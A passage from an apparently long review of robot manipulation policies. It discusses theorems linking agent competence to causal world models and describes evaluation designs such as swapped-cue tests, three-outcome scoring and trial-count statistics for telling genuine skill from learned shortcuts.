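The reversed instructions test whether the policy follows language when its training data show the opposite behaviour. In the recordings, the robot put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the researchers asked it to do the reverse. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although their data only showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models, but the microwave task depended on an image generator that turned the words into a picture of the goal, so the policy only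 had to make the scene match the picture. The result shows that the policy and image generator together can overcome a habit in the data, which is a weaker claim than saying the policy can do so from words alone.

A person also supplied part of the solution to the air fryer task by breaking it into steps such as "open the air fryer". Asking only for a cooked sweet potato would not have worked. The researchers later trained a second policy to give these instructions, and the robot then did about as well without the person. They needed no new recordings of arm movements, so the robot must already have been capable of the individual steps.

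Much of this ability seems to come from varied data. When Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, performance on new short tasks fell far more than when they removed a random 20%. They put success at 60–80% on unseen tasks and unseen combinations of task and robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks. They also acknowledge that it is hard to be sure a task is unseen, because such a large dataset may contain related tasks that nobody recorded on purpose.

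### Maps and game boards

Some agents that do well in new settings have also learned the structure of those settings. In 2023, Wijmans and colleagues trained blind simulated agents to reach a target point in unfamiliar buildings using only a sense of their own movement. The agents succeeded about 95% of the time. The researchers could use the agents' memories to reconstruct maps of the spaces the agents had moved through, although the network had no component designed for mapping. A second agent, given the first one's memory from the end of a trip, made the same trip by a shorter route, so the memory held information about the building that an agent could use to navigate.

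*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites similar evidence from a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the board state from the model's activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike any in training. The edits are stronger evidence than a successful probe because they show that the model's output depended on the information.

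Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) warn in *General agents contain world models* that this kind of argument can be circular. They argue that requiring an agent to respond sensibly to an edited board amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. The Othello study avoids this problem because the researchers measured whether the response was sensible instead of assuming it would be.

### Why adapting to change requires a causal model

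These findings concern particular networks, but Richens and Everitt prove a result that applies to any agent, however it learned. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. If an agent has no regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its choices are enough to reconstruct the environment's causal model, which specifies what affects what and with what probabilities. If the regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can work out low-regret decisions.

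The proof makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of values, and they include every common cause.
- The agent does well under every change that sets or shifts variables without regard to the others, and under random mixtures of such changes. It knows which change or mixture it faces.
- No single decision is best in every situation.
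- The agent's decision affects its reward but not the environment.

Even then, the result can fail in environments whose probabilities happen to balance exactly, but almost no environments are like this.

A case with two variables shows how the reconstruction works. A robot has to bring either a mop or a wrench to a kitchen it can't yet see, where a pipe may be leaking and the floor may be wet. The mop is worth 3 points on a wet floor and 1 on a dry one. The wrench is worth 2 points if the pipe leaks and nothing otherwise. The table gives the mop's value minus the wrench's.

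| | Floor wet | Floor dry |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe leaks | +1 | −1 |
| Pipe doesn't leak | +3 | +1 |

An observer knows these values, can see which tool the robot brings, and wants to find $p$, the chance that the floor gets wet when someone makes the pipe leak. When someone does so, the mop's average advantage over the wrench is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. If someone makes the pipe leak and keeps the floor dry, the advantage is −1, so the wrench is better.

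Now suppose that someone makes the pipe leak in either case, but leaves the floor alone with probability $q$ and keeps it dry otherwise. The robot knows $q$ but not which of the two happened. The mop's average advantage is

$$q(2p-1)-(1-q)=2pq-1,$$

so the best choice changes from the wrench to the mop at $q=1/(2p)$. The observer tries different values of $q$. If the robot starts bringing the mop at $q=0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8.

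With an intact pipe, the same method might give a 10% chance of a wet floor. The difference between 80% and 10% shows that leaks make floors wet. To test whether wet floors cause leaks, someone wets or dries the floor by hand, and the observer uses the robot's choices to work out the chance of a leak. If that chance is 30% in both cases, the state of the floor has no effect on the pipe.

A robot that had learned only the correlation would make a mistake here. With these numbers, a floor that is dry for ordinary reasons lowers the chance of a leak from 30% to about 9%, but a floor that someone has dried by hand doesn't lower it. Suppose someone dries the floor with probability $q$, and otherwise makes the pipe leak and keeps the floor dry. A robot using the 9% figure would start bringing the mop at $q\approx 0.55$, although the wrench is better until $q\approx 0.71$. It would lose reward only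 for values of $q$ between these two. Testing under every mixture would expose the error, but testing under a few could easily miss it.

The assumption that decisions don't change the environment holds for tasks such as labelling images but not for most robot control, where reaching for a cup may knock over a bowl. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks where decisions do change the environment, but they don't prove it.

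### What it takes to achieve many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues do allow actions to change the environment's state. They keep its rules fixed and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the complete state and can reach any state from any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, so $\delta$ stands for a failure rate.

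Let $P$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, Richens and colleagues construct an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies, for $n>1$,

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

If $P=0.7$ and the failure rate is 20%, the estimate is within 23 percentage points of the truth for $n=11$ and within about 7 for $n=101$. The agent's estimates for rare events can still be far off relative to how often those events happen.

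The procedure offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a grasp works 70% of the time. The agent has to make ten attempts, and its first action commits it to either at most $r$ successful grasps or more than $r$. For $r=6$, a perfect agent commits to more than six, which has a 65% chance. For $r=7$, it switches to seven or fewer, which has a 62% chance. The switch at 7 out of 10 reveals the success rate of the grasp. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives a complete model for predicting what each action will do.

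The researchers tried a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error in the reconstructed model shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Agents that aim only for the next state are an exception. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that action is to work. It makes the same choice whether two actions work 90% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned the probabilities, and that no procedure could extract them from its choices.

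They also point out that coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than achieving many goals in a fixed one. If two things always change at the same moment, an agent can predict both without learning which causes the other. A robot that follows many instructions in one kitchen therefore gives weaker evidence against shortcuts than one that also copes when someone rearranges the kitchen.

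### Chance and hidden information

The original theorem covers agents that see everything and never choose at random, and few robots meet both conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because the goals are either-or, so an agent that tosses a coin each time achieves at least half the best possible success rate even though its choices reveal nothing. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, with only two sequences to choose between, are enough.

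Cifuentes also covers agents that see only part of the state, but the result requires goals defined in terms of the hidden state. It holds even for an agent that sees the same image everywhere, which could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may not have to learn the hidden state.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) bases the tests on observations, which suits a robot with cameras better. The agent bets on whether it will observe some event after a fixed series of actions. If the event has an 80% chance, betting the wrong way cuts the chance of winning to 20%, a loss of three quarters. An agent whose average loss on such bets is 3% can therefore bet the wrong way at most 4% of the time. The agent only has to do well on average, not on every test.

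The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose the camera shows the same closed drawer at two moments, one before the robot has searched it and one after. If the best bet at one moment is the opposite of the best bet at the other, and each has an 80% chance of winning, a policy that treats the two moments alike has an average win rate at least 37.5% below the best possible. A policy with a smaller shortfall must have kept some information about the search.

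Bets of this kind show only whether the agent puts an event's probability above or below one half. Nayebi recovers the probability itself by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. To succeed, the agent also needs to learn only the distinctions that the tests depend on. If no test depends on telling the cup from the bowl, an agent can have no regret without having learned which one to reach for.

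### What follows for robots

No robot experiment has met the premises of these theorems, and a finite number of trials can't establish them. Ai and colleagues tested how well π0.7 followed instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, but a kitchen with only 20 two-valued features would have over a million arrangements. Richens and Everitt's theorem also requires success under random mixtures of changes. Regret is also hard to measure, because it depends on the best possible result. The operators' 80.6% at folding shirts is a useful comparison, but these were their first attempts, so a better result is probably possible.

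The theorems imply that an agent without a causal model must do badly under some change, so a tester who suspects a shortcut has good reason to keep looking for that change. But a bad result doesn't prove that the agent lacks a causal model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned how its environment works and still fail because it plans badly.

A reconstructed model also doesn't show how the agent makes its choices. The proofs use only what the agent does, so they would also apply to a table that listed the right action for every goal and every history. Such a table would contain all the information in a world model, but looking up an action in it would involve no prediction. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. Evidence that the agent uses the model has to come from experiments like the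 one with the edited Othello boards.

A policy can succeed in new settings and still rely on a shortcut. The CoinRun agent described earlier moved skilfully through levels it had never seen, but it pursued the wrong goal. A robot that grasps unfamiliar plates in unfamiliar kitchens may likewise have learned to grasp well but still choose its target out of habit.

Failure in a new setting can be just as misleading. Expert operators failed in about one in five attempts to fold a shirt on the UR5e, even though they had already learned to fold shirts with other robot arms. Similarly, a policy that fails when the camera moves may still be skilled when the camera stays where it was in training.

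## How can a test separate skill from a shortcut?

When a robot fails to clear a table in a new kitchen, it may have chosen the wrong object or dropped the right one. If it succeeds, it may have handled both parts well, or the kitchen may have looked much like one in its training data. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026) argue in *Position* that a success rate can't separate these explanations, so rising benchmark scores don't establish that VLAs have learned how objects behave.

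Some researchers divide a VLA's work into semantic mapping, which identifies the objects and what the person wants, and physical decisions, which fit the movement to an object's weight, friction and shape. To test the physical part, they keep the meaning of the task the same and change the physics so that success requires a different movement. For example, they might fill an opaque jug that was always empty in training. The image and the instruction stay the same, but the arm has to grip harder.

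Chen and colleagues also question where a policy's success comes from. Researchers usually call an object new if it doesn't appear in the robot demonstrations, although the vision-language model may have seen thousands of pictures of it. Because benchmarks include only feasible instructions, they can't show whether a policy can still recognise an impossible or unsafe request.

The argument holds for any single success rate on a fixed test, and some developers accept it. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that standard scores don't reliably distinguish generalisation from matching familiar patterns. It relies mainly on out-of-distribution tests instead, including LIBERO-Plus, where its policy scored 91.4%.

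But the argument doesn't show that testing is impossible. The paper's title says that VLAs "Cannot Be Verified to Perform Physical Reasoning", while its text makes the narrower claim that current benchmarks don't verify it. The paper also goes too far in saying that still images and text can't, at any scale, teach a model about mass or friction. A caption can mention that a cast-iron pan is heavy, and in many VLAs the vision-language model is further trained on robot recordings, which contain the results of actions.

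Chen and colleagues propose controlled variation, which means changing either the meaning of a task or its physics while keeping the other fixed. They would also score separately whether the robot chose the right object and whether it completed the task. They suggest, for example, asking for "the heavier cup". If the cups look alike, though, even a skilled robot can only guess until it has lifted both, so the test has to allow for that.

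### Swapping the pairs

Controlled variation can also expose a shortcut. Suppose that in training, requests for object C always came with camera viewpoint A, and requests for object D with viewpoint B, much like the tissue bag and the snack bag described earlier. To check whether the policy relies on the viewpoint, researchers can place both objects on the table and request D from viewpoint A and C from viewpoint B.

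The swapped task has to be feasible, or a failure won't show whether the policy relied on the cue. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) uses new combinations of skills already demonstrated to the robot. *SC3-Eval* (2026) keeps the workspace, objects and instruction style of a table-clearing task and changes only which objects go where. A person can also check feasibility by steering the robot through the swapped task while seeing only the policy's camera images.

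Before running the test, the researchers write down what each hypothesis predicts. Suppose a skilled policy should succeed in 80% of swapped rollouts, slightly below its usual 90% because the combination is new. A policy that follows the viewpoint should succeed in only 5%, mostly by accident. Each result then changes the odds between the hypotheses:

$$\frac{P(\text{skill}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{skill})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{shortcut})}\times\frac{P(\text{skill})}{P(\text{shortcut})}.$$

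A success multiplies the odds for skill by $0.80/0.05=16$, and a failure multiplies them by $0.20/0.95\approx0.21$. If the odds start even, two successes and one failure make skill about 54 times as likely as the shortcut.

With the training pairs, both hypotheses predict 90% success. A success multiplies the odds by $0.90/0.90=1$, and a failure by $0.10/0.10=1$, so even a thousand successes leave the odds unchanged.

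The test works well only if the policy is good at the original task. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 21.2% of rollouts on single-arm tasks with nothing changed. If a policy with the skill would succeed 20% of the time after a swap and one using the shortcut would succeed 5% of the time, a success multiplies the odds of skill over shortcut by only 4, and a failure multiplies them by 0.84.

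The researchers should also report the two swaps separately. A policy that always goes for D would pass when D is the target and fail when C is. Its average pass rate would be about 50%, which could look like partial reliance on the viewpoint.

### Scoring three outcomes

A policy can fail without using the shortcut, because the unfamiliar combination might disrupt its movements. This seems to have happened to SmolVLA in the viewpoint test by Gerigk and colleagues. Researchers can tell the two causes apart by recording whether the robot took the requested object, the object the cue predicts, or neither. The table gives illustrative predictions for the swapped pairs.

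| Hypothesis | Requested object | Object paired with the viewpoint | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| Viewpoint shortcut | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| Disrupted movement | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The shortcut and disrupted movement both predict 5% success, so the success rate can't distinguish them. Recording whether each failed rollout ends with the object paired with the viewpoint or with neither object can. Each rollout that ends with the paired object multiplies the odds for the shortcut over disruption by 17, and each that ends with neither object divides them by 9.

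*MESA* (2026) gives an example of a cue that predicts a policy's wrong choice. Its policies picked a tomato over a similar-looking object when the tomato was on the left, a familiar position from training. When the tomato was on the right, every policy except π0.5 took the lookalike on the left. The policies that failed could pick up an object, but position influenced their choice more than the name in the instruction.

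In their counterfactual tests, Fang and colleagues came close to three-outcome scoring. They published how often each policy completed the requested task and how often it completed the old training task. If no rollout completed both, π0 completed neither in about 45% of rollouts and π0.5 in about 26%. π0's low score on the requested tasks therefore comes less from doing the old task and more from completing neither.

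The scoring rule also has to cover mixed behaviour. In the spatial tests, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of rollouts and the old target in 37.1%. These total more than 100%, so it must have touched both in some rollouts. Researchers could score each rollout by the first object lifted, if they choose this rule beforehand.

Averaging the outcomes into one score loses some of this information. For example, an average of 0.5 on the shortcut score that Xing and colleagues used could mean that the robot clearly took the shortcut in half the rollouts, or that it hesitated between the objects in all of them. Reporting the number of rollouts with each outcome avoids this problem.

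### Partial reliance

Suppose the robot succeeds in 4 of 10 swapped rollouts. Comparing only full skill with a full shortcut gives odds of $16^4\times0.21^6$, or about 5.7 to 1 for skill (calculated before rounding the 0.21). With 3 successes, the odds would be about 13 to 1 for the shortcut. One rollout can change the verdict because neither hypothesis fits the result. A skilled policy would get exactly 4 successes in 0.6% of such tests, and a policy that follows the viewpoint would do so in 0.1%.

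A third hypothesis is that the policy follows the viewpoint in half its rollouts and the instruction in the rest. It predicts a 42.5% success rate, which would produce 4 successes in 10 about 25% of the time. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, this one has a 97% probability after the test. The probability of full skill is 2%, compared with 85% when the shortcut was the only alternative.

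These percentages depend on which hypotheses we included. A policy that always chooses the correct object but often drops it could also succeed four times. If most failures involve choosing the object paired with the viewpoint, that supports partial reliance on the viewpoint, whereas dropping the requested object suggests clumsiness.

The researchers could also vary the strength of the cue by moving the camera in small steps from A to B while still asking for D. A policy that relies on the viewpoint should choose D more often as the camera approaches B, while a skilled policy should do about equally well throughout. Some policies may instead blend the cues within a single movement, like the earlier policy that reached for a point between the cup and the place the bowl indicated.

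### How many trials are enough?

Ten swapped rollouts are enough to separate the two extreme hypotheses. If the researchers judge a policy skilled when it succeeds at least four times, a skilled policy will fail the test about once in 1,000 times, and a policy that follows the viewpoint will pass about as rarely.

Measuring how much a policy relies on the cue takes far more rollouts. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate, using a method that captures the true value in about 95% of experiments. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the Wilson formula, which works reasonably well even for small samples:

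$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} .$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of trials and $z$ is about 1.96.

| Observed success | 10 trials | 20 trials | 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–28% | 0–16% | 0–7% |
| 50% | 24–76% | 30–70% | 37–63% |
| 80% | 49–94% | 58–92% | 67–89% |

*Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a Bayesian alternative, which gives a probability for every possible success rate. If all rates are considered equally likely before the test, $s$ successes in $n$ trials give a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $n-s+1$. After 8 successes in 10 trials, the probability that the true rate is above one half is about 97%.

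Mild reliance on a shortcut is much easier to detect when a test records three outcomes instead of just success or failure. Suppose a policy follows the viewpoint in a tenth of its rollouts, which lowers its success rate from 80% to 72.5%. An 80% chance of detecting that drop would require about 500 rollouts each from this policy and a fully skilled one. But the policy would also take the object paired with the viewpoint in about 10% of rollouts, compared with 2% for the skilled policy. The same chance of detecting that difference would require about 130 rollouts of each.

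*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) warns that comparing two policies by checking whether their intervals overlap can mislead. Suppose one policy succeeds in 25 of 50 trials and another in 36 of 50. Their intervals, 37–63% and 58–83%, overlap, yet a direct test of the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

All these calculations assume that the rollouts are independent. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements. Both policies always succeeded from three arrangements and mostly failed from another. Fifty rollouts from one arrangement would therefore reveal little about the others. Similarly, ten rollouts with each of five new cups provide a sample of only five for judging how a policy handles new cups in general.

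Many published results leave out even the number of trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands gave this number.

### Fixing the predictions in advance

Researchers can easily find a hypothesis that fits a result they have already seen. Preregistration guards against this. Researchers post their hypotheses, experimental design and planned analysis on a public, time-stamped site before they start, and later report any departures from the plan (*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, 2023). For the swap test, they would register the predicted rates, the scoring rule, the starting arrangements and the number of rollouts.

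*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require pre-registration. It can also be hard to do well. Participants in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) struggled to turn a broad question into exact specifications before seeing how the work would go. A swap test is easier to specify because the suspected cue determines most of the design. A failed prediction can also be informative. For example, repaired reasoning text restored much less of a robot's success than Trinh and colleagues had predicted.

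An ordinary significance test is unreliable if researchers check the results as they go and can stop when the numbers happen to look good. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops sequential tests that allow for early stopping, and reduces the number of trials further by scoring partial progress. The odds calculation also remains valid under repeated checks. If the shortcut hypothesis is correct and the odds start out even, the chance that they ever reach 100 to 1 for skill is at most 1%, provided the researchers fixed both predictions beforehand.

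The people scoring the rollouts can also introduce bias. Three members of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip over the cup. Two scored it as a failure and one as a success. The team recommends writing detailed scoring criteria before the evaluation, mixing rollouts from different policies within a session, and hiding from the evaluator which policy is running. In a swap test, the evaluator also shouldn't know which pairs appeared in training.

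### Real and simulated trials

A simulator can run thousands of swapped rollouts and restore the exact starting arrangement each time. Real trials include effects that a simulator may get wrong, such as sensor noise, contact forces and control delays (*X2Real*, 2026), but someone has to reset the scene and watch the robot every time. *RoboColosseum* (2026) spread this work over a network of robots and collected 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. The variety in such trials makes them informative but also hard to reproduce.

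*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) is about how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval. In a simple version of the correction, suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated rollouts, and researchers repeat 40 of the same starting arrangements on the real robot. On those 40, the policy succeeds 75% of the time in simulation and 60% on the real robot. Subtracting this 15-point gap from 70% gives an estimate of 55% for real success. SC3-Eval collected this kind of data for seven versions of π0.5, using a world model as the simulator and 36 or 37 matched starts per version.

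This correction can fix an average, but it can't reveal a cue that the simulator leaves out. If a policy relies on glare from a real window and the simulated window has no glare, testers have to make the swap in the real room. A sensible plan is to use simulation to find which swaps hurt performance, then repeat those on the real robot along with some that appeared harmless.

### Choosing what to vary

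Published taxonomies can help researchers think of cues to test. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 kinds of change and groups them by whether they affect the first camera image, the instruction, or the actions an expert would take. The grouping also helps predict what a skilled policy should do. A new table colour affects only the image, so the robot should perform the task as before. Asking for the knife instead of the carrot changes the instruction and the right action, so the robot should move differently.

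Changing an object's mass or friction without changing how it looks affects only which action is correct. Chen and colleagues want this kind of physical test, but only two of the 15 earlier efforts that Gao and colleagues compare included it. *EBench* (2026) separates some of these demands by changing the background, the objects and the wording separately and then together, but only the new objects change the physics.

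A policy's success with one kind of change may not predict its success with another. When Gao and colleagues compared policies on a real robot, those that coped well with one visual change tended to cope well with others, with an average correlation of 0.84. The average correlation between changes of different kinds was only 0.02. These figures are rough, since the study compared few policies and ran five trials per condition. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 38% to 96%.

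A taxonomy lists factors, but it doesn't show which values occurred together in training. Moving the camera to a new position tests whether the policy can handle a new view, but it may never reveal that a viewpoint from training makes the robot choose a particular object. Researchers have to examine the training data to find such pairs. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare test tasks directly with a policy's training data.

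Testing every pair of 22 kinds of change would take 4,620 rollouts, at 20 for each of the 231 pairs, and would still cover only one example of each pair. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that researchers can claim generalisation only to the changes they declared and tested.

### Cues nobody thought to test

The hardest cues to find are the ones nobody listed. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After the lab was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues tried the same arrangements again, and the policy failed all eight times. If the reorganisation had made no difference, the chance of all 13 successes falling among the first 20 attempts would be about 0.2%. Something in the room evidently mattered, but the result doesn't show what it was or whether the policy had used it as a cue.

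Researchers can find which changed feature caused the failure by restoring half of the changed features and testing again. If success returns, the cause is probably in that half, and they can split it further. With 16 changed features and one responsible, four rounds are enough. The search is harder if two features jointly caused the failure, since restoring either half may only partly restore success.

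Testing in randomly chosen homes can reveal cues that nobody suspected, but it tends to miss those that are rarely wrong. If a cue points to the wrong action in 1% of homes, a test in 50 homes has about a 60% chance of including none of those homes. Researchers who suspect a particular cue can deliberately set up a situation where it points to the wrong action.

Detailed records of each rollout can hint at a shortcut even when the robot succeeds. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared π0.5 with Cosmos Policy, which predicts future camera images along with its actions. On LIBERO, π0.5 had a success rate of 96.6% and Cosmos Policy 98.0%. But in rollouts where the software could track the target, objects that should have stayed in place moved about 19 times as far with π0.5. A policy that often pushes the wrong object before succeeding may start towards it because of a habit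 learned in training, or may just control the arm imprecisely. Swapping the objects' positions would help distinguish between these explanations.

Internal analysis can suggest other cues to test. Mai and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to find features they label memorised, which respond only to particular episodes or objects. *Embodied Interpretability* reports an internal measure that predicts how well a policy generalises out of distribution. Such a measure could help researchers choose which policies to examine first, but they would still have to identify the cue.

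Suppose a memorised feature is active only when the camera is at viewpoint A. Researchers could suppress it while asking the robot for D from that viewpoint. If the robot then chooses D instead of C, the feature was contributing to the wrong choice of C. But moving the camera also changes which wall it sees, so the cue might be a poster on the wall. Covering the poster while leaving the camera in place would separate the effect of the poster from that of the viewpoint.

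Behavioural tests can also correct misleading conclusions drawn from a policy's internals. After task scrubbing, probes could still decode the task from π0's image features, but the swap test provided no evidence that this information determined the robot's choice.

A policy that passes a test of one cue may still rely on that cue when other cues reinforce it, as the blue towel did in the experiment with coloured cups. Researchers who have tested colour and background separately should therefore also test them together.
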